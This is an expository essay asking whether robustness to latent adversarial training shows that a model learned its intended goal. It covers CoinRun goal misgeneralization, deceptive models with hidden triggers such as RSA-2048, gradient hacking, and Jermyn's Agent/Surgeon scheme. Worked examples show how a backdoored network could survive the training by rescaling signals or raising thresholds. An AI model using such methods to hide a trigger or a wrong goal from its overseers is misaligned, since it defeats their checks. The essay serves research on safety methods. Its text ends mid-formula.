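# Whether robustness to hidden-state perturbations shows that a model learned the intended goal

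## What the question asks, and how training on disturbed hidden states works

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for making neural networks behave reliably in situations their developers did not test. A neural network computes its output in stages, and the numbers it computes at an intermediate stage are its hidden state, or activations. In LAT, a search procedure called the adversary searches for small changes to these numbers that make the network misbehave. Further training then adjusts the network until it behaves well despite the changes. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) took the method from earlier work on image classifiers and from posts by AI alignment theorists, and applied it to language models as well.

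Suppose the training works, and no small change to the hidden state makes the model misbehave any more. This is evidence about the model's outputs under one kind of stress. To conclude that the model has learned the intended goal, the objective its developers want it to pursue in every situation it may meet, we would also need to know what its behaviour is directed at, including in situations that neither the training nor the tests contained.

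### Behaviour, capability and objective

Someone who reports that training has dealt with a bad behaviour may be making any of three easily confused claims: that the behaviour no longer appears, that the model has lost the capability for it, or that the learned objective has changed. The third claim is the one that matters for the inference above. The learned objective is whatever the trained model's behaviour is in fact directed at, in both familiar and unfamiliar situations.

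These claims call for different tests. To test a claim about behaviour, it is enough to run the model on many inputs and look at what it does. For capability, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a model as capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning gets it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning can be a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. By that standard, a model can pass every behavioural test and still have an unwanted capability. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted capabilities without removing them. In its experiments, models trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge regained, on average,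 more than half of their lost performance after retraining on just two examples of the forgotten material, even if they had been through LAT.

An objective is harder to identify, because one has to test the model in situations where different objectives call for different actions. Shah and colleagues call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, with no further tuning. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals, and the model need not represent any of them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a stricter notion for networks that search through possible actions and score them. Such a network has a mesa-objective, the criterion its own search uses, which they distinguish from the behavioural objective that an observer would infer from its behaviour.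 A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, and in their view only a system's internal workings can show whether it searches. The term "learned objective" covers both cases. It assumes only that the model's behaviour tends toward some outcome and that this tendency carries over to new situations.

The three claims can be true or false independently. If a model refuses to explain how to build a weapon but explains it after a little retraining, its behaviour had changed but it had kept the capability. A model that has lost the relevant knowledge may still have the same goal as before but be unable to achieve it. A model that has learned the intended goal may still be able to do the harmful thing, but doesn't do it. Proving that a model has lost a capability therefore provides little evidence for or against its having learned the intended goal.

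### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration that a model can perform well in training while pursuing the wrong objective comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward, to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. After training the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, the experimenters moved the coin to random accessible places and tested the agent without further training.

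The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally went straight past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues an objective that matched the intended goal only in training. They distinguish it from loss of competence, and an experiment by Shah and colleagues shows both failures in one agent. This agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and received repeated penalties.

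In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the coin experiment as a benchmark for their own algorithm. Across 50,000 test levels, the standard agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Most of the coins the agent collected were therefore on its way. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin, so a weak pull towards the coin cannot be ruled out.

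The failure doesn't show which objective the agent had learned, since "go right" and "go to the wall" both fit. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test this. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The system also contained a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training. Although the critic was trained together with the agent on the same reward, it learned a different wrong target, giving its highest estimates to positions just before the wall.

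The experimenters could not have predicted this from the training results, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are the same event on the training levels. If they had rewarded the agent for reaching the end instead, it would have received the same rewards at the same moments, and the training algorithm would have made the same adjustments. Even perfect success on those levels is therefore no evidence for one goal over the other. Which goal the agent learns depends on what Langosco and colleagues call inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions more readily than others. Moving right seems to be easier to learn than finding a coin.

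Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (go right) is also optimal for the true goal (get the coin). Such a level never produces a training signal against the proxy. Adding a few distinguishing levels may not help. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels distinguish the two goals, a policy that follows the proxy perfectly everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore end with that policy whenever α is no larger than ε. Their theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. In CoinRun, when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often.

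The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, so the case differs from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification, where developers or users give the model an imperfect proxy. Robust competence in new situations also doesn't show that a model learned the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a theorem of Richens and Everitt that an agent robustly capable in an environment must have learned the environment's true causal workings. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it can't be used to find out what the goal is.

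### Hidden states and the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has its own list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its hidden state. Researchers call the channel that carries the hidden state from layer to layer the residual stream. The research series Transformer Circuits Thread describes each layer as reading from the stream and adding its own result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the accumulated result into probabilities for the next token. Changing a hidden state partway through the stack therefore changes the input to all the later layers.

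The simplest such alteration is activation steering, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes as shifting the hidden state along a chosen direction while the model runs, without changing its weights. Experimenters commonly compute the direction by subtracting the average activations on one group of examples from the average on a contrasting group.

Direct edits of this kind can put a model into a hidden state that no real input produces. Such a state is called off-manifold, while a state that some real input produces is called reachable. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under fairly mild assumptions that steering almost surely takes a model off the manifold. Intuitively, there are finitely many prompts of limited length, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and shifting one of them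 by a vector would land exactly on another only by coincidence. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

The theorem covers only exact matches, so a state that no prompt reproduces exactly might still lie close to one that some prompt does. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three open-weight models, and the states they found were well away from the steered ones, though no such search can cover all prompts. Casper and colleagues observe that the hidden states in LAT also need not be ones that a real input could produce, and they regard this as part of the method's promise.

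### The training loop

LAT starts by cutting the network in two at a chosen layer. The first part, *f*, turns an input *x* into a hidden state *f(x)*, and the second part, *g*, turns the hidden state into an output. Run normally, the network computes *g(f(x))*. The adversary adds a change δ at the cut, so that *g* receives *f(x)* + δ instead. Casper and colleagues write the whole procedure as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

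where θ stands for the network's weights, *y* for the output the developers want on each training example, and the loss ℒ for a number that grows as the actual output departs from *y*. The bound ε is the perturbation radius, the largest change, measured by a chosen norm, that the adversary may add to a hidden state. For language models the norm is usually ordinary Euclidean length.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The network processes an example up to the cut. The adversary starts with some δ, calculates how a slight change in each component of δ would affect the loss, and takes a step in the direction that raises the loss. If δ is then outside the permitted radius, the adversary moves it back to the boundary. Repeating these steps, a method called projected gradient descent, produces a change tailored to that one example. The training algorithm then holds δ fixed and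 adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the disturbed hidden state. The adversary has to start again for the next batch because the weights have changed.

Training settings vary between papers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 500 training steps, with 16 adversary steps in each and a radius of 6.0, and the adversary disturbed the token embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) used 60 training steps, 8 adversary steps and a radius of 2.0, again at four depths, on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. It also included loss terms that kept performance on harmless prompts from deteriorating. Casper and colleagues clip the disturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch, to reduce the risk of pushing them into an irrelevant region.

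Activations differ in scale between networks and between layers, so a radius of 6.0 in one model is not necessarily a larger disturbance than 2.0 in another. Casper and colleagues concede that the size of the perturbation is hard to interpret and hard to choose on principle, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying a range of values. The inference about goals assumes that the model resists *every* small disturbance, but "small" here means within a radius chosen by trial and error. Training also shows resistance only to the disturbances that a gradient search of a given length found, not to every one within that radius, because the search climbs towards a nearby peak of the loss and may miss a higher one.

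In the targeted variant, which Sheshadri and colleagues developed for language models, the adversary looks for the change that makes a specific bad output most likely, rather than the one that makes the good output least likely. The weight update then typically pushes the model towards the good output and away from the bad one with that change applied, so the developers need both a harmless and a harmful answer to each prompt.

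Casper and colleagues want models to withstand differences between development and deployment that nobody has identified beforehand, and they use hidden-state changes as a substitute for the inputs they cannot think of. They state that the threat they have in mind is not an attacker with access to the hidden state, and that resistance to such edits is not their ultimate aim. One of their test cases is backdoors, which they call trojans. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model may answer harmful requests only if the prompt contains a certain invented keyword. Because the trigger can be anything, developers who do not know it are very unlikely to find an input that exposes the behaviour, so ordinary adversarial training has no examples of it to train on.

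Their other examples of unforeseen failure are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), new kinds of attack, and events too rare to show up in testing. These don't include pursuit of a wrong goal, and the formula has no term for a goal. It compares the network's outputs on the training examples with the outputs the developers asked for.

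## Arguments that hidden-state attacks reach failures that inputs miss

Alignment theorists proposed LAT because they were worried about wrong goals, although its formula has no term for them. Their concern was a deceptive model, one that behaves well during training because it recognizes training, then pursues some other objective once people rely on it. Such a model is hard to make misbehave while anyone is watching, and the case for attacking hidden states starts from that difficulty.

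### A trigger that no tester can write down

Ordinary testing works against faults that occur at random. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, calculates how well. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on *n* training inputs, will meet *m* more in deployment, and has the same unknown probability of misbehaving on each one. If every value of that probability was equally likely at the outset, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). After a million inputs without a failure, the chance of at least one in the next ten thousand is about 1%.

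The calculation assumes that training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. A deceptive model misbehaves only when it detects a difference between the two, which Hubinger calls conditional defection. His main example, from Paul Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two unpublished primes. Finding the primes is far beyond known methods, but checking a proposed pair takes a single multiplication. If a model behaved well unless its input contained the two primes, even a tester who understood it perfectly couldn't produce an input that triggers the misbehavior. Training would have no misbehavior to correct, and the model would misbehave years later, when someone published the primes.

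Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy would also work as a trigger. A model triggered by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, would be even harder to test, because nobody knows whether such a proof exists. Hubinger also mentions a model that checks whether the year is 2030. A tester can type that date, but would first have to think of trying it.

### Describing the input instead of producing it

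Christiano's relaxed version of adversarial training makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a class of inputs instead of producing an actual input. He calls such a description a pseudo-input. For example, anyone can write the pseudo-input "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Christiano wanted it to be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if there is one, but still reasonably easy for the model to behave acceptably on all of them. The second requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on them.

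Hubinger turned the idea into a penalty to apply during training. Let *x* be an input met in deployment, α the description that the adversary has chosen, and *C*(*M*, *x*) the event that model *M* behaves unacceptably on *x*. The penalty is

$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x),\; x \sim \text{deploy}\big)$$

The left term is the probability that a deployment input fits the description. The right term is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on an input that fits. Their product is the probability that both happen, so with accurate estimates it never exceeds the model's overall probability of unacceptable behaviour. It equals that probability when the description covers every input on which the model fails. If one deployment input in a million contained the factors and the model defected on 99% of those, the penalty would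 be 0.99 in a million.

Weighting the penalty by how likely a deployment input is to fit a description also removes the need to ban unfair descriptions, such as "inputs that would make the model try to kill everyone". Any model fails on such inputs by definition, but if the model is safe, almost no deployment input fits the description, so the penalty stays near zero.

Both probabilities are estimates, as the subscript on *P* indicates, made by an overseer that Hubinger builds by amplifying the model itself, with humans involved at least at the beginning. The relaxation removes the need to find an input, but without inputs that contain the factors, the overseer has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. Hubinger concludes that the overseer would need to know more about the model than the model does. The overseer starts out uncertain, so it doesn't have to prove that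 a bad model is bad, only remain unconvinced that it is safe. The harder condition is that some competitive, safe model must be transparent enough for the overseer to become confident in it.

Acceptable behaviour is also a lower standard than pursuing the intended goal. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable. Christiano hoped that a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average would be good enough. A CoinRun agent that runs harmlessly past the coin might well meet that standard.

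### The Agent and the Surgeon

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, replaced the description with a direct change to the model's hidden state. He imagines two systems, an Agent in training and a Surgeon. The Surgeon sees the Agent's hidden state and output, and alters the hidden state to make the Agent do badly. Casper and colleagues later wrote essentially the same training loop as a formula.

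A model that defects only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must contain a signal for whether the factors have appeared and a switch that depends on that signal. If the Surgeon finds the switch and flips it, the Agent defects during training even without the factors, and the large loss lets the training algorithm correct the behavior. Jermyn compares this to intrusive thoughts, in that the Surgeon can put the idea of hurting people into the Agent on a harmless input, and training then teaches the Agent not to act on it.

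The remaining layers compute what the model would do, so no overseer has to estimate it. But this scheme has no counterpart to Hubinger's other probability, how likely the situation is to arise in deployment. A hidden state that no input could produce counts as much as a common one, so the limits on the Surgeon have to account for likelihood.

Jermyn thinks the Surgeon would be too powerful without limits. If the aim is to train a language model never to write the word "kill", the Surgeon can always cause a failure by pushing the final layer's activations towards that word. He would keep the Surgeon out of the last few layers, let it alter perhaps 10% of the activations in any one layer, and cap the size of each change. He expects experiments on small models to find suitable limits, because if the Surgeon has too much freedom, developers will easily notice that the Agent always does badly.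 They could then loosen the limits as the Agent improved. He would also keep the Surgeon much simpler than the Agent, since a complicated adversary might acquire an objective of its own and train the Agent to serve it.

### The containment argument

A Surgeon that finds some failures is useful, but the strongest theoretical claim for hidden-state attacks is that they could rule out failures on inputs nobody has thought of. With *f* and *g* again the parts of the network before and after the cut, let *R* be the set of reachable states, meaning *f(x)* for every possible input *x*. Let *S* be a set of hidden states to test, and *G* the set of outputs that the developers accept. Then

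$$R \subseteq S \;\text{ and }\; g(h)\in G \text{ for all } h\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(f(x))\in G \text{ for every input } x$$

Every input's hidden state belongs to *R* and therefore to *S*, where the model's output is always acceptable. This proof covers even inputs that nobody can write, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048.

The set *S* will normally contain unreachable states too, and Casper and colleagues think this could let LAT make up for failures that developers haven't identified. The extra states don't weaken the guarantee, but they do mean that a failure somewhere in *S* doesn't show that any input would cause it. They also make training harder. If *S* included every conceivable hidden state, the network would face Jermyn's unrestricted Surgeon and could not win. So *S* has to be large enough to contain *R* but small enough that a useful model can behave well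 on all of it, which is the same balance that Christiano wanted for pseudo-inputs.

LAT as researchers practise it doesn't establish either condition. Its *S* consists of the balls of radius ε around the hidden states of the training examples. These balls contain *R* only if every reachable state lies within ε of some training example's state, including whatever state the factors of RSA-2048 would produce. Choosing ε by trial and error doesn't ensure this, and one commenter on Jermyn's post doubts that small changes could flip a strong switch at all. A gradient search also doesn't check the model's output at every point within the balls. Success at LAT is therefore evidence that unseen inputs are less likely to cause failures, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much of *R* the balls cover, which nobody has measured.

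Even if both conditions held, what this showed about the model's goals would depend on *G*. The argument as stated needs a standard that applies to outputs regardless of the input, such as "never gives instructions for making a nerve agent". A model that met this standard could have any objective that doesn't require such instructions, or it could have one that does require them but be unable to output them. The guarantee would still be very valuable against a deceptive model whose plan depended on a forbidden output, since the plan could not succeed that way. A University of Oxford project that builds on latent adversarial training aims to provide this type of guarantee by ensuring that no input, adversarial or otherwise, can elicit a response that violates clearly defined safety constraints.

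The intended goal requires different actions in different situations, so certifying that a model follows it would take a standard that gives the right output for each situation. If the developers had such a standard and could verify the model against it in every reachable state, they would have shown that the model's behaviour always fits the intended goal, which is most of what anyone could ask for. LAT has only the labels of its training examples. When the adversary moves the hidden state away from *f(x)*, LAT still uses the original *y* as the desired output, whatever the new state represents.

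If this training were applied to the CoinRun agent, the label would be "move right" on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end. The adversary might push the hidden state towards one that represents a coin on the left. The label would still be "move right", so the training would reinforce going right regardless of where the hidden state represents the coin as being. The agent could become perfectly robust to these perturbations and still have the wrong goal. Nobody appears to have run the experiment, but this result would follow from the labels if the adversary found such a perturbation.

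*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several ways in which a model's alignment with its developers' intended goals can break down, including shifts in the inputs, worst-case prompts, a misspecified reward and failures of human oversight. A complete containment guarantee would address shifted inputs and worst-case prompts, to the extent that *G* captures what the developers care about. It would not address a misspecified reward or poor oversight, which can make *G* or the labels wrong.

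### Abstract concepts in later layers

Casper and colleagues have another reason to expect hidden-state attacks to reach many failures, even with a modest radius. They argue that hidden states become more compressed, abstract and structured as information passes through a network. People can ask for a poison recipe in countless ways, such as through role-play, in code or in a language that the safety training neglected. If a later layer represents all of these requests similarly, one perturbation there may have the same effect as many different prompts. Casper and colleagues hypothesize that failures that are hard to trigger with inputs will often be easier to trigger by perturbing hidden states.

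Hidden-state attacks on language models are also easier to optimize than text attacks, regardless of how abstract the hidden states are. An adversary can follow a gradient to change a hidden state by any amount in any direction, but text is made of discrete tokens, so there is no gradient to follow from one word to the next. Part of the benefit of latent adversarial training (LAT) could come simply from better search.

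The layers that Casper and colleagues attacked give the abstraction hypothesis mixed support. They tried several and chose those that performed well with and without attacks. In image networks this was the first layer after the convolutional ones, close to the output. In transformers a relatively early layer worked best, and for their text classifier they used layer 3 of 24. If abstractness were all that mattered, a later layer should have done better. The transformer result doesn't refute the hypothesis, though, because an early perturbation also passes through more of the network, so it can disrupt more computation, and training has more layers in which to correct the result.

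Testing LAT on attacks absent from training is more direct. The talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes checking whether a model's robustness to hidden-state attacks and to retraining on a few examples predicts its robustness to inputs that are hard to foresee. Such a correlation could help developers choose between models even if no set of perturbations contained all the reachable states. But it would predict behaviour, and two models with different goals could score equally well.

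### Whether the Surgeon's task is really easier

In a comment on Jermyn's post, Zeyu Qin objects that selectively modifying the inner state is no easier than searching for adversarial inputs. Qin gives no argument for this objection, but it challenges the premise of the whole proposal.

A Surgeon with no limits can cause every failure that an input can cause, along with others that no input can. If some input *x\** would make the model misbehave, the Surgeon can add δ = *f(x\*)* − *f(x)* to the hidden state of a harmless input *x*. The result is the hidden state of *x\**, so the rest of the network produces the same output as it would for *x\**. A Surgeon limited to a radius around *f(x)* may miss some failures that inputs can cause, since *f(x\*)* may lie outside that radius.

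A harmful change may exist without the Surgeon being able to find it. In the RSA-2048 case, the difficulty depends largely on which layer the Surgeon edits. At a layer where the network has read two candidate numbers but not yet multiplied them, the Surgeon must supply the factors to make the check succeed in the normal way, which is the original problem. After the multiplication, it only needs to change the result. This difference matters less in transformers, because an early change can travel along the residual stream past the layers that do the check. The Surgeon could write "factors found" into the stream directly, provided later layers read it there and nothing overwrites it.

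The Surgeon would still have to discover which change means "factors found". A gradient shows how the loss responds to very small changes, so if the switch does nothing until its signal crosses a threshold, the gradient may be zero everywhere below that threshold. A search using larger random changes could cross it, but would be looking for one direction among thousands. Qin's objection is therefore serious if the Surgeon is tightly limited or the switch doesn't respond gradually. It is weaker if the switch responds smoothly and the Surgeon can reach it, which is the kind of network Jermyn has in mind. He admits that the method would fail if the Agent's internal calculations were in effect encrypted, though he thinks this unlikely in models that aren't actively trying to deceive.

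### Training before deception is established

Jermyn worries about deceptive models, and he concludes that LAT has to begin before a model becomes deceptive because it cannot make a model safe once robust deception has developed. His "weak suspicion" is that early deception consists of a small circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. If the Surgeon finds the switch at this stage, it can force the model to defect during training, and the algorithm can then correct it. Later, the model might learn to influence its own weight updates (gradient hacking) and so hide the switch in a structure that the Surgeon can't read.

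Hubinger likewise accepts that his penalty procedure may fail on a sufficiently bad model, as long as training never passes through one. Both proposals aim to steer a model's development, and neither offers a test for a finished model of unknown history.

The plan depends on deception developing gradually. A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested that a more capable model might become deceptive and hard to read in a single step, leaving no period in which small changes expose it. Jermyn agreed that he was assuming this would not happen. He thought the assumption was safer for a model trained from scratch than for one assembled from pre-trained parts, which could more easily turn deceptive all at once. The commenter proposed training the Surgeon in step with the Agent or giving the Surgeon more computing power, and Jermyn liked the idea.

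Casper and colleagues planted trojans in networks that were already trained, and only then applied LAT. This is a fair test of whether LAT removes an existing hidden fault, but not of Jermyn's claim that starting early would stop deception from forming. A planted trojan also does nothing to protect itself from training, unlike the deceptive model he describes.

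## Reasons a model can be robust and keep the wrong goal

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes a network's weights until the network behaves well at every hidden state the adversary finds. Different changes can achieve this, and some of them leave the network's objective the same. This can happen even if the network isn't deceptive and doesn't resist training.

### Three changes that pass the same test

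Suppose one direction in a network's hidden state carries a signal *t* that measures how strongly the network detects some trigger. The signal is between 0 and 1 on ordinary inputs and 10 on inputs that contain the trigger. Whenever *t* exceeds 3, the trigger threshold, the network switches from its usual behaviour to pursuing a different objective. The trigger could be a planted keyword or, as Jermyn worries, evidence that training is over. The numbers are illustrative, and a real network would probably spread the signal and the rule over many weights.

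Suppose developers don't know the trigger, so they run latent adversarial training (LAT) on ordinary inputs with a radius of 4. The adversary can use the entire radius to raise *t* from 1 to 5, which makes the network misbehave and produces a high loss. The network has to behave well at every value of *t* up to 5 to keep the loss low.

Training could achieve this by deleting the rule, so that *t* has no effect. It could also raise the threshold to 6, which the adversary can't reach on ordinary inputs but which is well below the trigger's 10. Or it could keep the rule and rescale the signal and the threshold together. If the layers before the cut triple the signal and the layers after it raise the threshold from 3 to 9, ordinary inputs give values up to 3 and the adversary can reach only 7, still below the threshold.

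| | Highest signal on ordinary inputs | Highest signal under LAT | Threshold | Signal on the trigger | Passes LAT | Trigger still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 5 | 3 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Rule deleted | 1 | 5 | None | 10 | Yes | No |
| Threshold raised | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Signal and threshold tripled | 3 | 7 | 9 | 30 | Yes | Yes |

Tripling both numbers doesn't change the network's behaviour on any real input, because 3*t* exceeds 9 whenever *t* exceeds 3. Raising the threshold changes its behaviour only on faint versions of the trigger, such as one that produces a signal of 5, which would have set off the old rule but doesn't set off the new one. Only deletion changes what the network does on the full trigger. All three networks get a perfect score from LAT, and repeating the attack on ordinary inputs with the same radius wouldn't distinguish them.

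### Larger radii and rescaled signals

With a radius of 9, the adversary can raise the signal from 1 to 10, the value the trigger produces. A network that behaves well at every value up to 10 therefore also behaves well on the trigger. This is the containment argument on a small scale. Raising the threshold no longer preserves the rule, because the threshold would have to be at least 10, and the trigger's signal would not exceed it.

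Rescaling still preserves the wrong goal. If the signal and the threshold both grow by a factor of 5, ordinary inputs give values up to 5, the adversary can raise them to 14, the threshold is 15, and the trigger produces 50. The factor can be much smaller if the threshold doesn't have to grow by the same factor. If the signal doubles, the adversary reaches 11 and the trigger produces 20, so a threshold of 12 separates the two. In general, scaling the signal by *k* leaves room for a threshold between *k* + 9 and 10*k*, so any factor above 1 is enough.

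This loophole also exists when training perturbs word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a language model's input. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) points out that a model could make perturbations of limited size insignificant by learning very large embeddings, and normalizes the embeddings to prevent this. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) also normalizes them, giving every entry a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Nobody appears to have measured whether hidden states grow in this way under LAT.

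A transformer can become more robust to perturbations of a fixed size by scaling up its hidden states, even if it keeps the wrong goal. Most transformers normalize the hidden state before each layer uses it. If every number in the residual stream tripled, including what later layers add, each layer's normalized input would stay the same, but a perturbation of a fixed size would have only a third of the effect.

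The remedy is to measure the radius in units of the signal's spread. In the example, ordinary inputs cover a range of width 1, so a radius of 4 is four widths. After the tripling, the width is 3 and the radius is 12. The adversary can then reach 15, which is past the threshold of 9, so rescaling does not protect the network. Raising the threshold to 6 on the original scale still works, because the trigger lies nine widths above the highest ordinary value and the adversary can cover only four.

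Casper and colleagues tried a normalization like this, multiplying each component of the disturbance by the standard deviation of the matching hidden-state component in the current batch, so that components that vary more received larger disturbances. They found no clear difference from using the plain radius. This suggests that rescaling doesn't explain their results, but they compared only overall robustness and performance, which wouldn't show whether one signal had grown.

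Normalizing each component separately doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the network copies *t* onto nine components and applies its rule to their average. A Euclidean radius of 4 spread evenly over nine components moves each by 4/√9, or about 1.3, so the average reaches only 2.3 and stays below the original threshold of 3. Normalizing each component doesn't change this, because each copy has the same spread as the original signal. The normalization would have to account for the copies varying together.

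The other gap concerns signals that hardly vary on ordinary inputs. If *t* stayed between 0 and 0.01 until the trigger appeared, a radius of four widths would be 0.04, and the adversary could barely move it. Casper and colleagues set a minimum size so that disturbances aren't too small. But with a minimum in fixed units, rescaling can again change the result for any signal whose spread is below that minimum.

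A separate comparison of layers set the perturbation radius to a fixed proportion of the activations' overall size. This prevents a network from making the perturbations relatively smaller by enlarging its entire hidden state. But the network can still triple one signal among thousands, with little effect on the overall size and therefore on the radius.

### Clipping and large switches

Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the minimum and maximum "across all neurons in the current batch", which could mean a separate range for each component or one shared range. If each component has its own range and the signal *t* is a single component, the adversary cannot push *t* above 1 at any radius, so the original network passes with its rule unchanged. A real input containing the trigger can set *t* to 10, but clipping excludes that value because no input in the batch contains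 the trigger.

Clipping all components to one shared range restricts the adversary less than giving each its own range. If the largest activation anywhere in the batch were 8, an adversary with a radius of 9 could raise *t* to 8 instead of 10, and a model with a threshold of 9 would pass. If some component normally reached 50, clipping wouldn't limit *t* at all. Separate ranges also restrict the adversary less when many components carry the signal together, because each can stay within its ordinary range while their sum goes further than it does on any ordinary input.

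Without clipping, the adversary may target hidden states that are unrelated to any input. Clipping can reduce this problem, but training may then miss the states that matter most for a hidden trigger, which actual inputs can produce but which are unlike anything in the training data.

The commenter on Jermyn's post who doubted that small changes could flip a strong switch raised a similar difficulty. In the RSA-2048 case, a single activation might be very large after the factors appear and very small otherwise. A Surgeon limited to small edits would have to find small changes to the many activations that feed into it, which might be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the Surgeon's edits instead, so that it could make a few large edits or many small ones.

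Jermyn liked the idea of a budget and proposed basing it on the Agent's weights. If inputs and weights are all about 1 in size, a network with *d* layers of *N* neurons can produce activations of at most roughly *N*<sup>*d*</sup>, so the Surgeon needs no larger edits. For ten layers of a thousand neurons, this limit is 10<sup>30</sup>, which is too large to restrict edits in practice. He added that multiplying the largest eigenvalue of each layer, a measure of how much the layer can amplify its input, gives a tighter limit. This limit grows with the weights, so it would also make rescaling less effective.

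Jermyn also suggested scoring the Surgeon on both the size of its edits and the Agent's loss, instead of limiting edits to a fixed radius. In the example, the Surgeon has to move *t* by just over 2 to trigger the original rule, and by just over 5 once the threshold is 6. If the resulting misbehaviour is bad enough, the larger edit is still worthwhile despite the penalty for its size. But a score that makes large edits worthwhile also makes it worthwhile to write the forbidden output directly into the hidden state, which Jermyn wanted limits to prevent.

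### The label after the disturbance

LAT could reinforce the CoinRun agent's wrong goal even though the agent had no switch between good and bad behaviour. This is because the label stays "move right" even when the perturbed hidden state represents a coin on the left. Training on that label could also penalize an agent that had learned the intended goal.

Two agents can both score perfectly on the training levels even though one seeks the coin and the other always moves right. The coin-seeking agent's hidden state contains a number *c* for how far the coin is to its right, and the agent moves right when *c* is positive and left when *c* is negative. The other agent doesn't use *c*. When the coin is three steps to the right, *c* is 3, and an adversary with a radius of 4 can change it to −1. The coin-seeking agent then turns left, which would be correct if the coin were on its left, but is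 an error under LAT. The other agent keeps moving right and isn't penalized.

Unlike ordinary training, LAT distinguishes between these agents, and it penalizes the one with the intended goal. To reduce the penalty, the coin-seeking agent could learn to ignore *c*, which would give it the wrong goal. It could also keep the intended goal by enlarging *c*, the same loophole that the network with the trigger used when it enlarged *t*. If *c* were 9 instead of 3, the adversary could reduce it only to 5, and the agent would still go right.

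The comparison assumes that the agents handle obstacles equally well and that the adversary does no other damage. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in image classifiers and distinguishes two ways they can fail after a small change to an image. A classifier may be too sensitive, changing its answer when the correct answer is still the same, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the correct one has changed. Training against disturbances up to a fixed size corrects excessive sensitivity, but it assumes that no disturbance within that limit changes the correct answer.

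They write *O*(*x*) for the correct label of an image *x*, with ⊥ for images that people can't label at all. For an image with label *y*, the smallest change that gives it a different label has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

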